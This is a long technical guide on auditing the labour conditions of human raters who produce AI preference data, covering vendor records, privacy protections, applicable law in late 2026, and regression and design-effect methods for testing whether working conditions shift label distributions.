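Developers publish little that an auditor could check. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators of openness, including whether they disclose their instructions to data workers. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40, although both the indicators and the set of companies had changed. In *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), Stability AI was the only developer that disclosed both its use of outside data workers and their wages. Silva reports that Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to say which annotation services they had used.

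Some developers have general standards for suppliers. Google has guidelines for the ethical sourcing of data work, and Microsoft has assessed human rights risks in its AI supply chain, including low wages, unpaid labour and unsafe conditions. Silva considers it nearly impossible to judge the effect of such measures without knowing more about the vendors and how developers oversee them. Amazon's cloud marketplace recommends data work vendors to customers. It screens these vendors for cybersecurity and for whether their staff sign non-disclosure agreements, but Silva found no indication that it screens them for labour conditions.

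In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it engages workers through data work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. It promises to work only with platforms that share its belief in fair pay and commit to safe workplaces, following wellness standards in its procurement contracts. The card does not name the platforms or give pay rates or limits on exposure. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the training material, again without naming a supplier. An auditor working with Anthropic should therefore ask for the wellness standards and the contracts, the dates each platform accepted them, and the results of any inspections.

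## Obtaining, checking and protecting the records

The companies that hold records of raters' work could lose clients if an audit found a problem, and raters could lose their jobs if the wrong manager saw those records. An auditor therefore has to settle who will see what before asking for any data.

### Who should run the audit

| Who | Access | Independence | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Labels, rubrics, purchase orders, often the platform logs | Low, since it may discover faults in its own training data | Keeping bad results private |
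| Vendor | Payroll, attendance, schedules, staff | Low, since the results could cost it the client | Editing records or choosing who gets interviewed |
| Outside auditor | Whatever the contracts grant | Depends on who chooses and pays the auditor | Going easy on a client to win repeat business |
| Regulator | Legal powers over companies in its own country | High on paper | Reaching only one link of the chain |
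| Workers' organisation | Testimony, payslips, members' own data | High towards the companies, though it also campaigns | Retaliation against members, and a sample of volunteers |

Regulators may have interests of their own. Kings Korodi, who co-founded an advocacy group for African tech workers, told Arends that governments lag on oversight because they want to attract outsourcing investment. A Kenyan inspector could also get a Nairobi vendor's payroll more easily than a California developer's rubric.

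Workers' organisations can get data through the workers themselves. EU law lets people request the data a company holds about them, so 50 raters could each request their own logs and pool them. Worker Info Exchange, a British non-profit, has helped Uber drivers do this.

An outside auditor who gets access through the developer's contracts is usually the most practical choice, as long as the audited vendor neither picks nor pays the auditor. The best evidence for this condition comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their emissions. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to a randomly selected group of factories, paid these auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other teams repeat some of the measurements.

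Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants they audited went on to pollute less. The experiment made several changes together, so it cannot show which mattered most. An audit of preference data could copy all of these changes by having developers pay into a fund, the fund pick the auditor, and a second team repeat part of the work.

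### Contract terms to agree before the first label

If a vendor never stored the time at which each task opened, it cannot supply that time later, however willing it is. The developer has the most leverage before it signs, so the original contract should include these terms:

- The vendor keeps raw event logs for a fixed period after the model's release, including skipped tasks, corrected labels and old versions of the project settings.
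- The vendor keeps payroll and attendance records for the same dates.
- The vendor warns the auditor before a software change removes a field.
- The auditor may choose raters at random and interview them in paid time, without managers present. Non-disclosure agreements don't apply to these interviews.
- Every subcontractor accepts the same terms.
- Each week, the vendor deposits a hash of its logs with a third party.

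A hash is a short string computed from a file. Changing even one timestamp changes the string, so the vendor could not edit last month's log undetected. The hash does not prove that the log was accurate to begin with.

Contract terms for subcontractors achieve little if nobody checks that they are followed. *Fairwork AI Ratings 2024/5* (Alyanak, Brittain and colleagues, 2025) assessed Humans in the Loop, a Bulgarian company that passes annotation work to partner organisations, some of them in conflict zones. Its contracts told partners to give every worker a form stating the project's terms, but the company had no way of knowing whether they did. It now collects the signed forms and pays partners only after they have resolved any discrepancies.

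### Comparing the logs with other records

The auditor should test the logging software first. Under China's standard for annotation security, GB/T 45674-2025, assessors carry out typical user actions on the platform and check that it logs them accurately. An auditor with a test account could work for 40 minutes, walk away for ten, open two tasks at once, and then compare the log with her own notes.

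Next, the auditor compares the platform log with payroll and contracts for the same people and dates. If payroll shows that a rater worked 40 hours in a week and the log shows 46 hours of activity, the vendor may have left out six hours of overtime, or somebody else may have used the account. The contract should show whether overtime earns extra pay, and an interview may explain the difference in hours.

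Payroll records show what a company sent, which can be more than workers receive. In late 2024, Humans in the Loop began asking at least 10% of its workers each quarter how much money they had received. According to Alyanak and colleagues, the first check found that workers in some places could be losing up to 40% of their expected earnings to taxes, bank charges and currency conversion. The company has since capped partners' deductions for bank and conversion fees at 10%. An auditor relying on the official hourly rate would have had the wrong pay figure for the worst-paid workers.

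| Pattern in the records | Possible problem | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's break starts and ends at the same minute | A supervisor filled in the breaks afterwards | A fixed lunch hour | Labels submitted during the "break" |
| Nobody is ever paid for more than 40 hours | Missing overtime | Software that locks accounts at 40 hours | First and last activity each day |
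| One account is active for 20 hours a day | Several people share it | Delayed uploads | Changes of device, reading pace, interviews |
| A rater's choices nearly always match a chatbot's | The chatbot is doing the judging | Both are usually right | Planted comparisons |

Shared accounts are especially misleading in an audit of fatigue. If a second person takes over an account after eight hours, its records will look like those of one rater who doesn't tire.

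Interviews can uncover problems that don't appear in any of the files, but only if raters trust the interviewer. Grace, the former Sama worker, told Arends that the company's on-site counsellors spent lunch with top management. An auditor who does the same will probably hear little from raters. She should draw names at random from the full list of raters, including people who have left, and contact them privately. Interviews can reveal account sharing only if the sample includes someone who does it and that person admits it. If 10% of raters share their accounts, 14 random interviews have a 23% chance of including none of them (0.9¹⁴), while 30 interviews have a 4% chance.

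### Raters who pass the judging to a language model

Some raters already ask chatbots for help, and some managers tell them to. The best-known attempts to measure this concern writing tasks. In 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West had 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk summarise medical abstracts. The researchers estimated from keystrokes and the style of the text that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. In a follow-up study on Prolific, they and other colleagues estimated around 30%. Asking workers not to use a model and blocking copy and paste cut this by about half.

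Those estimates are a poor guide to preference ranking in 2026. Chatbots have improved since then, and a summary contains clues about its origin that a click on "A" does not. A rater's agreement with a chatbot is weak evidence that the rater used one, because careful raters will often reach the same answer.

Planted comparisons are better at detecting raters who copy a chatbot's choices. Suppose the auditor finds 20 pairs where a popular chatbot reliably picks the worse response, while careful people choose the better one 85% of the time. A rater working without a chatbot should get about 17 right. One who always copies the chatbot will get almost none, and one who copies it half the time will get eight or nine. The test misses anyone using a chatbot that doesn't make the same mistakes.

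The auditor should flag labels suspected of coming from a chatbot but keep them in the dataset. If raters turn to a chatbot more often at the end of a long shift, deleting those labels would hide one way that long hours affect the data.

### How Fairwork assesses data-work companies

Fairwork, based at the Oxford Internet Institute and the WZB Berlin Social Science Center, scores companies on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Each area is worth two points, and a company can earn the second only after the first. Researchers read contracts and policies, ask managers for evidence, and survey or interview workers. They award a point only when the evidence supports it, so a company may score low because it broke a standard or because it failed to prove that it met one.

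Fairwork (2025) scored 16 online work platforms in *Fairwork Cloudwork Ratings 2025*, using survey answers from 776 workers in 100 countries. Three translation and freelance platforms got eight out of ten. Platforms that supply data work or research participants did worse: Prolific got five, Appen three, Remotasks two, Clickworker one and Amazon Mechanical Turk zero. Only four of the 16 could show that most of their workers earned at least the local minimum wage.

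A separate report by Fairwork (2025) gave four out of ten to Appen's site in Cavite, in the Philippines, where about 1,400 people did data work. The site earned a point for pay and none for conditions, while Appen's platform for freelancers earned both points for conditions and none for pay. The two sets of standards are not identical, but an auditor should still not give every rater at a vendor the same company-wide score.

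At Cavite, 129 people, about 9% of the workforce, answered the survey, and 14 gave interviews. One in five respondents struggled to meet their targets and were reprimanded when they missed them. Workers who moderated content said it came back to them in dreams and when they were off duty. Management provided a tool that blurs images, but acknowledged that workers have to remove the blur when it stops them moderating properly.

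Fairwork doesn't aim for representative samples, so the percentages may not hold for the whole site. It also didn't examine any labels, but its way of protecting respondents is worth copying. Appen's managers emailed the invitation to all staff, but workers signed up on a separate page using private contact details. Management at one of the online platforms had sent out some of the invitations, so the researchers collected more answers than they needed to keep the platform from knowing whose they used.

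Companies can improve their score by changing their policies during the assessment. Appen made 15 changes, and Humans in the Loop made 14 and finished with six out of ten. The changes are good for workers, but the final score may reflect better conditions than those under which raters produced older labels. An auditor studying those labels should use the dates of the changes instead of the final score.

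### Why announced factory audits miss abuses

Appen agreed to be assessed and hosted the researchers' visit. Clothing and electronics factories have had decades of practice preparing for such visits. In 2006 *BusinessWeek* described Chinese factories that kept a second set of payroll records for auditors and coached workers on what to say. The Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi received a respected labour certificate in August 2012, about three weeks before a fire there killed more than 250 people.

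Research suggests that such failures are common. Sarosh Kuruvilla, a labour scholar at Cornell, and his colleagues studied some 40,000 audits from 2011 to 2017 and found that around 45% rested on false or unreliable information. In a 2016 study of nearly 17,000 audits, Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill found that auditors reported fewer violations when they had visited the factory before, had less training or experience, worked in all-male teams, or were paid by the supplier. These correlations don't isolate the effect of advance notice, although notice gives managers time to coach workers and prepare false records.

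Surprise visits are of little use when raters work from home, so the auditor instead names a random past week, without warning, and asks for all its logs by the next day. If the developer runs the platform, these would be hard for the vendor to fake, because its attendance file would have to be consistent with thousands of timestamps it doesn't control. If the vendor also runs the platform, all the files come from one company, and the auditor has to rely more on interviews and deposited hashes.

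### Keeping the logs from becoming surveillance

Appen stopped using screen-monitoring software as one of its 15 changes. This removed a possible source of data for auditors, but workers had good reason to welcome it. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) cites a November report by Eurofound, an EU agency, in which more than 40% of platform workers reported intrusive surveillance, limited autonomy and game-like pressures.

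An audit that adds to this could also spoil its own data, because raters who know that managers read the idle times will avoid pausing to think. The following arrangement reduces both problems:

1. The vendor sends its work records, and the developer its labels, to a third party such as a university.
2. The third party replaces the raters' IDs with new codes and alone keeps the linking key, the table that connects the codes to people. The old IDs won't do, because the vendor knows whose they are.
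3. Raters who wish to can answer wellbeing questions, sending their answers straight to the third party. Managers never learn who took part.
4. The third party joins the data, runs the auditor's analysis and releases results only for groups of at least ten people.
5. The contracts forbid the developer and the vendor to use anything collected for the audit to discipline, rank or dismiss raters, and set a penalty for doing so.

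The third party can still test whether distressed raters choose differently, since it holds the individual answers. Only the published results have to be aggregate. The ban on disciplinary use should also cover what raters admit in interviews. If the auditor hands over the names of people who share accounts, raters will admit nothing more to her, so she should report only how common the practice is.

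A minimum group size may not protect a small group if readers can work out its average from the figures for larger groups. Suppose a report gives an average of 12 on the CORE-10 distress questionnaire for all 30 raters at a site, and 11 for the 26 who work days. Readers can subtract the totals (360 − 286 = 74) to find that the four night workers average 18.5, well above the level associated with depression. The third party must therefore check each new figure against those it has already released.

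### Why a small site needs no names to be identifiable

If only one of the 12 raters at a site works nights and speaks Swahili, a file that lists site, shift and language identifies her as surely as her name would. Exact times make identification even easier, because a manager who remembers that a rater was away on two particular Tuesdays and left early on a Friday can look for the rater code whose records show the same gaps. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found in 2013 that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95% of people in the phone records of 1.5 million.

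Results for large groups can also reveal individual answers, for example when all ten people in a group report severe distress.

Because the analysis of fatigue depends on clock times, the third party can use them to calculate the variables the auditor needs, such as hours since the shift began, and release only those variables, without dates. It can also combine small sites, though this hides differences between them. Humans in the Loop, for example, had only about 125 active workers in an average quarter. Alyanak and colleagues chose not to publish the list of places where their survey respondents worked.

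### The law in December 2026

| Law or standard | Requires | Permits | Restricts |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | A lawful basis, a clear purpose and notice to raters | Pseudonymous work logs that meet those conditions | Health data, unnecessary detail and open-ended storage |
| EU Platform Work Directive, where states have adopted it | Reports to authorities, and explanations of automated monitoring | Ordinary records of work on the platform | Data on emotional or psychological state, and off-duty tracking |
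| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | Documentation of where training data came from and how the developer curated it | Records of working conditions, which it does not mention | Nothing specific to these records |
| China's GB/T 45674-2025, a recommended standard | Logs of times, people and actions, plus records of assignments and corrections | Records of hours, pay and exposure, which it does not mention | Nothing specific to these records |

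The GDPR covers raters in the EU, and often raters elsewhere if an EU-based company handles their data. A Kenyan rater working for an American vendor will usually depend on Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019. Under the GDPR, replacing names with codes does not by itself make data anonymous. But in September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice accepted that coded data may fall outside the rules for a recipient who has no realistic way of identifying anyone. A developer with the shift rota of a 12-person site would find it hard to claim that it cannot identify the raters.

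Answers to a distress questionnaire are health data, which companies may process only in limited cases. Explicit consent is one such case, but European regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer. Consent is easier to defend when an outside body asks the questions and the employer never finds out who agreed. Detailed monitoring will also often need a formal risk assessment beforehand.

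The Platform Work Directive covers work done in the EU through digital labour platforms, including online work. It could therefore protect a freelance rater in Milan but not Sama's employees in Nairobi. Human Rights Watch's *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (2026) lists several limits on data use, including bans on monitoring private conversations and tracking people off duty. Platforms must also consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing monitoring systems, so they might have to do so before adding new logging for an audit.

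The directive's ban on data about workers' emotional or psychological state applies to platforms' automated monitoring and decision-making systems. A voluntary survey by an independent third party seems to fall outside the ban, but a platform that fed the answers into its own task-allocation software would violate it. Auditors should check how national law words the ban before collecting anything.

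Most countries have no such wording yet. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers*, reported that all but four member states missed the 2 December 2026 deadline. Europinione names the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Germany was still drafting its law in the autumn (Angene, 2026, *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)*). The Czech draft would make platforms register with the labour inspectorate, and Szabová (2026), in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, expected its main provisions to start on 1 January 2027. A directive does not bind private companies until a state turns it into national law, so an auditor in Berlin cannot yet rely on the directive against a vendor.

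Where the Platform Work Directive applies, labour authorities will receive some useful data. Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Platform Work Directive including mandatory data sharing requirements* describes a duty to report how many people work through a platform and on what contractual terms, and a power for authorities to ask for clarification. These figures could help check a vendor's headcount, but they won't show how long a rater had worked before choosing one response over another.

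The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has had power to enforce them since August 2026. Models put on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Developers must document how they obtained and selected their training data and, where applicable, how they looked for identifiable biases. A regulator could argue that this includes biases caused by working conditions, but the text does not mention raters' hours or pay. Most of the documentation is available to authorities on request but not to the public.

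China's standard comes closest to requiring the logs an auditor wants. It expressly covers people who score or rank several responses to the same prompt. For each correction, it calls for a record of the original label, the new label, who was responsible for each, and the times. No one may both label and review within the same task. The standard took effect on 1 November 2025. The sales listing *GB/T 45674-2025 English PDF* (2025) classes it as recommended, so it binds a vendor mainly when a contract or another rule refers to it.

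CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from a research centre at Georgetown University, is an English translation of the standard's 2024 draft, which differs from the final text. The draft says safety labels should make up at least 30% of the annotation for fine-tuning, while the final text recommends at least 3% of a dataset. Under either version, somebody has to read the unsafe material, and the standard sets no limit on how much one person may see.

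## Linking the records to label distributions

Once the third party has the developer's labels and the vendor's work records, it can link them and test whether raters chose differently under different working conditions. The hardest parts are deciding what to test and judging how much independent evidence the labels contain.

### Building the table

The finished table has one row per label. The third party starts from the label file and adds columns to it in this order:

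1. It matches each label to the platform log by rater code and item ID, which adds the times when the rater opened and submitted the comparison.
2. It converts all times to one time zone and attaches the pay, rubric and other terms in force for that rater at that moment, taken from the change log.
3. It calculates the hours since the shift began and the rater's prior exposure, using only events from before the rater opened the item.
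4. It adds measurements of the two responses, such as their length, made by someone who can't see the labels or the conditions.
5. It counts the rows again. If 12,000 labels went in and 12,340 came out, some labels have matched two log entries, perhaps because raters reopened a task.

The second step needs exact times. In the sample change log, Vendor 1 replaced hourly pay with pay per comparison for its Nairobi raters at 06:00 UTC on 11 March. A rater who submitted a label at 08:30 Nairobi time that day (05:30 UTC) was still on hourly pay. Matching by date alone would put her label in the wrong group.

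### Choosing outcomes

An outcome is a figure calculated from the labels that could differ between conditions. An auditor should choose a few before seeing any results.

| Outcome | Labels that count | What could change it even if raters stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Share won by the longer response | Pairs that differ in length | Bigger differences in length |
| Share won by the more validating response | Pairs in which one response validates more | More prompts about grief |
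| Share won by the refusing response | Pairs in which exactly one response refuses | More dangerous requests |
| Share won by the first response shown | All except ties | A stronger model placed first more often |
| Share of ties | All | More evenly matched responses |
| Share marked "much better" | All except ties | Less evenly matched responses |
| Consistency on anchor items | Comparisons a rater sees twice | Memory of the first choice |

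In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) distinguish a dataset's measurable preferences, meaning the ways its paired responses differ, from its expressed preferences, meaning the differences that predict the labels. For example, a pair of equally long responses cannot show whether a rater likes length. They find the measurable preferences with a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks the difference between two responses into 32 components, about four of which are active in any one pair. A language model then describes each component in words. Neither step uses the labels, so an auditor can find out what a dataset can measure and choose the outcomes before seeing the results.

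The baseline has to come from the same project because people's preference for refusals varies between datasets. In votes from Arena, Movva and colleagues found that refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 percentage points, after controlling for length. In Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered the win rate by 14 points. The auditor should therefore calculate how often the refusing response wins separately for harmless, dangerous and borderline prompts.

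The auditor needs a rule for deciding which of two responses is more validating. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose sorting a response's sentences into those that validate the user's feelings, those that ask questions and those that redirect the user towards advice or resources. The validation-to-redirection ratio is (V + 1) / (R + 1), where V and R count the validating and redirecting sentences. Suppose that in the example of the grieving user, Response A has four validating sentences and one piece of advice, and Response B has one sentence of sympathy and six suggestions. Their ratios are 5/2 = 2.5 and 2/7 ≈ 0.29, so A is more validating. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk designed the ratio for studying chatbots' answers and have not yet tested its reliability, so an auditor should check a sample of the sorted sentences by hand before using the ratio.

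If the software randomises the order of the responses, the first one shown should win about half the time. On Compar:IA, a French government website where the public compares chatbots, model A won 49.94% of the 137,113 votes that Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed in *What Wins a Vote?*. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which documents an earlier NVIDIA dataset, reports a 5.1% difference between the two positions. Raters may have favoured the response they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the responses in that position.

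An even overall split between options A and B can hide individual raters' opposing habits. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of experts' aesthetic judgments, the share of wins for option A ranged from 52.8% to 70.0% across raters, and the share of ties from zero to 25.7%. The auditor therefore needs both figures for each rater as well as for the whole project.

Ties also affect the other outcomes. Suppose rested raters judge 1,000 pairs, prefer the validating response in 480, prefer the other in 320 and call 200 a tie. The validating response wins 60% of the pairs that aren't ties. Late in the shift, the raters stop declaring ties and split those 200 pairs evenly. The validating response now wins 580 of 1,000, or 58%, although the raters' preferences haven't changed. Counting each tie as half a win for each response gives 58% in both cases, so the auditor should calculate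 the share both with ties excluded and with ties counted as half-wins.

The three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives only weak evidence that stated strength measures how firmly a rater holds a view. Raters chose the same side again in 34 of the 46 comparisons they had first marked "much better" (73.9%) and in 17 of the 29 they had marked "slightly better" (58.6%). The difference of 15 points has a standard error of about 11, even if every comparison is independent, so it could easily be chance. The auditor can still track how often raters use the strong options, especially where these require extra work.

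### Anchor items

When a rater judges the same pair under two conditions, the pair itself cannot explain a change in her choice. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the more widely used RLHF datasets rarely have the same person judge an output twice, but argue that even a small set of repeats would be informative.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes a design that auditors could adapt. Its annotators rated how similar two responses were, then rated some of the pairs again after a substantial delay, with the responses in reverse order. Each repeat rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale. On a preference scale, a one-point change can turn a slight preference into a tie, so the same stability would be less reassuring. Reversing the order matters for preferences too, because otherwise a rater who always picks the first response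 would appear perfectly consistent.

The study also included pairs of identical responses. In preference work, a rater who calls one of two identical responses "much better" probably hasn't read them, and a group that keeps choosing the first one has a position bias.

Consistency alone does not show which way choices move. Suppose raters judge 300 anchor items once at low exposure and once at high exposure, and repeat their choice on 240. Of the 60 choices that change, 40 move towards the validating response and 20 move away from it. If each change were independent and equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time. The validating response's share of choices has risen by (40 − 20) / 300, or 6.7 percentage points. Raters should see half the items at high exposure first, because otherwise the auditor cannot distinguish the effect of exposure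 from the effect of seeing a pair for the second time.

### Why a rater's general mood cancels out

A rater in a bad mood may think less of everything she reads. If her mood adds the same amount m to both scores, it disappears from the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ((r(A) + m) − (r(B) + m)) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

In the earlier example, scores of 11.2 and 10.4 gave the same prediction as 1.2 and 0.4 because both pairs differ by 0.8.

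Ratings of single responses, unlike pairwise comparisons, vary with how generous each annotator is. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators who rated the same outputs gave average scores of 2.86, 3.31 and 4.35. If they had compared the outputs in pairs, a generous annotator would have raised both outputs equally, leaving the preference unchanged.

A rater's state can change a comparison only by changing the weight she gives to something that differs between the responses. If distress makes her give validation more weight, response A, which is more validating, gains more than response B, and the difference between their scores might grow from 0.8 to 1.4. The auditor therefore has to test whether a condition changes the weight on a feature, not whether exposed raters are harsher or kinder overall.

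### The regression model

The following model, a form of logistic regression, gives the probability that rater j chooses response A on item i:

P(A chosen) = σ(θᵢ + (β + bⱼ + γ·c)·d + (π + hⱼ)·p)

| Symbol | Meaning | In the invented audit below |
|---|---|---|
| d | Feature difference between the responses | +1 if A is more validating, −1 if B is |
| c | The condition | 0 for low exposure, 1 for high |
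| β | Average weight on the feature when c is 0 | Preference for validation at low exposure |
| γ | Change in that weight under the condition | The effect the audit is looking for |
| bⱼ | How far rater j's own weight differs from the average | One rater likes validation more than others |
| p | Position | +1 if A came first, −1 if B did |
| π and hⱼ | Average pull of the first position, and rater j's departure from it | A habit of choosing whatever comes first |
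| θᵢ | Item effect: how much better A is for other reasons | A is more accurate |

Multiplying out the first bracket gives the term γ·c·d, the interaction between the condition and the feature. If β is 0.08, γ is 0.24 and the pair is otherwise even, a rater with low exposure chooses the more validating response with probability σ(0.08), or 52%, and a rater with high exposure chooses it with probability σ(0.32), or 58%.

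The condition never appears as a separate term, for the same reason that mood cancels. If the file assigns the letters A and B arbitrarily, a separate term for exposure would test whether exposed raters prefer the letter A. The rater effects are attached to the feature and the position for the same reason. An auditor who suspects that tired raters choose the first response by default can add the product of c and p.

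Estimating the item effects θᵢ requires several raters per pair, ideally with different exposure, so that the model can compare their choices on the same two texts. If each pair has only one label, the auditor has to drop θᵢ and adjust for measured features, topic and severity instead. Even with several raters per pair, exposed raters may be working on different prompts from unexposed ones. Raters may prefer validation more strongly in answers about grief, regardless of what they read earlier in the day, so the model also needs interactions between d and the current item's topic and severity.

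Each of these extensions has precedents. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) reviews versions that include features of the compared objects, as well as a home-advantage term from sports statistics, which plays the same role as the position term here. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) applied a hierarchical version, with separate parameters for each annotator, to clinicians' judgments about mental healthcare. A hierarchical model pulls the estimates for raters with few labels towards the average, so that three unusual choices do not produce an estimate of a strong preference.

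Leaving out the rater effects can produce false findings. *Two Emojis of Difference* compared eight systems on 290 items with its three annotators. The differences between systems were highly significant when tested against the leftover variation between individual ratings (F = 18.62), but not when tested against the annotators' disagreement about which systems were better (F = 0.59, p = 0.76). The second test is the right one for a conclusion meant to hold beyond those three people. If raters react differently to exposure, γ should likewise vary by rater.

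#### A precedent from public votes

Zilinskas and colleagues fitted a similar model to the Compar:IA votes, with the amount of bold text as a feature and the length of the conversation as the condition. After one user message, a one-standard-deviation increase in bold text was associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning, a weight of 0.263. The interaction for longer conversations was −0.191, which reduces the weight to 0.072, or 7.4% higher odds.

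The pattern barely changed when the weight on each formatting feature could vary by subject. Visitors chose whether to continue a conversation, so longer conversations may have differed from shorter ones in many ways. The same problem affects raters' exposure when they can choose or decline tasks.

The weight on one feature depends on which others are in the model. Bold text was associated with 27.0% higher odds when it was the only feature, and 19.0% when headers, lists, code blocks and emoji were included. Adding length and language features on a slightly smaller set of votes reduced the figure to 11.0%. If validating answers tend to be longer and exposed raters start to favour length, a model without an interaction between length and exposure will attribute some of that change to validation. The auditor should report γ with and without the length terms.

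The effects of very similar features may be impossible to separate. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) estimated the effects of 24 response features using 15,000 comparisons. Two of the features measured explicit and implicit agreement with the user, and their effects were so hard to separate that the paper calls the individual sizes potentially unreliable. An auditor with separate measures of sympathy, validation and warmth may do better to combine them into one score.

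#### Guessing and changed preferences

Tired raters may guess more often. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) models guessing by assuming that each rater follows the Bradley–Terry probabilities with some probability q and otherwise chooses at random. With q = 0.8, a response type that would win 70% of comparisons without guessing wins 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66%, and one that would win 30% wins 34%.

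Guessing pulls every share towards 50%, from above or below. If exposure weakens raters' preferences for accuracy, brevity and validation together, inattention is a better explanation than a new taste for comfort. A rise from 30% to 34% for validating answers would fit either explanation, so the auditor should look at several features before interpreting it.

### An invented audit of 60 raters

Suppose 60 raters each judge 200 pairs in which one response is more validating than the other. Forty raters have low exposure throughout the project and 20 have high exposure.

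| Exposure | Labels | Won by the validating response | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8,000 | 4,160 | 52% |
| High | 4,000 | 2,320 | 58% |

The gap is six points, in the direction that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict. It also moves away from 50%, so guessing alone cannot explain it. If all 12,000 labels were independent, its standard error would be

√(0.52 × 0.48 / 8,000 + 0.58 × 0.42 / 4,000) = 0.0096, or 0.96 points

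The 95% interval would run from about 4.1 to 7.9 points. But each group of 200 labels comes from one person, and some people like validation more than others. With a different 20 people in the high-exposure group, the gap might have been much smaller.

Even if the intraclass correlation (ρ) among each rater's labels is as small as 0.02, raters' underlying shares vary with a standard deviation of √(0.02 × 0.25), or about seven percentage points, when labels are split roughly evenly. In the low-exposure group, roughly two-thirds of raters would then have an underlying share between 45% and 59%.

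The design effect converts ρ into a correction. For groups of n labels each,

D = 1 + (n − 1)ρ = 1 + 199 × 0.02 = 4.98

The variance of each group's share is 4.98 times what it would be if the labels were independent, so the 12,000 labels carry about as much information as 2,400 independent ones. The estimated gap is the same, but its standard error is √4.98 ≈ 2.23 times as large, rising from 0.96 to 2.14 points. The interval now runs from about 1.8 to 10.2 points, so the evidence for a gap is much weaker.

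An auditor can estimate the correction from the data. If all raters had the same taste, their shares over 200 labels would differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. With ρ at 0.02, the standard deviation is about 7.9 points. The design effect is the ratio of the two variances, about 5.

A bootstrap gives a similar answer by repeated sampling. The analyst draws 40 low-exposure and 20 high-exposure raters at random, allowing repeats, keeps all of their labels and recalculates the gap. The spread of the gaps over 1,000 rounds shows the uncertainty. Zilinskas and colleagues had to redraw individual votes because the Compar:IA data doesn't identify visitors. They also redrew whole calendar weeks as a check, but could not test whether votes by the same person resembled one another.

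Unequal workloads make the problem worse. If half the raters gave 40 labels each and the other half gave 360, the average would still be 200, but most labels would come from the raters who gave 360. The n in the formula becomes the sum of the squares of each rater's label count, divided by the total number of labels, which gives 328 and a design effect of about 7.5. Such differences are common. In the Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), raters made a median of 67 comparisons, but a long tail did far more. They were also told to follow their personal preferences instead of a rubric, which probably makes each person's labels more alike.

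### When raters resemble one another

Raters at the same vendor may also make similar choices because they share schedules, managers and material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate the effect with 1,000 raters in groups of 200, one label from each rater and a correlation of 0.1 within groups. The design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, so the 1,000 labels carry about as much information as 48 independent ones.

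Hiring more people at the same vendors would barely help. As a group grows, its labels approach the value of 1/ρ independent labels, which is ten here, so five groups can never be worth more than 50 independent labels. An audit needs more groups, such as vendors, sites or shifts with different conditions.

The figure of 48 is illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF raters, and they chose 0.1 to show how much the result depends on it. At 0.01, the design effect would be about 3, and the 1,000 labels would be equivalent to about 334 independent ones. Whatever its size, the correlation would affect the precision of an estimate but not the average shift in the labels.

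The vendors in the invented audit also differ in another way:

| Vendor | Low exposure | High exposure |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3,200 of 6,400 (50%) | 400 of 800 (50%) |
| B | 960 of 1,600 (60%) | 1,920 of 3,200 (60%) |
| Both | 4,160 of 8,000 (52%) | 2,320 of 4,000 (58%) |

Exposure makes no difference within each vendor. Vendor B's raters choose the validating response more often at both exposure levels, and they supplied 80% of the high-exposure labels but 20% of the low-exposure ones. That difference in share accounts for the whole six-point gap.

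To account for this, the regression includes an interaction between vendor and d, which gives each vendor its own weight on the feature. A plain vendor term would fail for the same reason as a plain exposure term. Whether the auditor should adjust for vendor depends on why the vendors differ.

The adjusted estimate of zero is also imprecise, because Vendor A had only four high-exposure raters and Vendor B only eight low-exposure ones. If ρ is still 0.02 within each vendor, the combined estimate has a standard error of about 2.6 points and an interval from roughly −5 to +5. The data no longer support a six-point effect, but they don't rule out a four-point one.

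### Missing data

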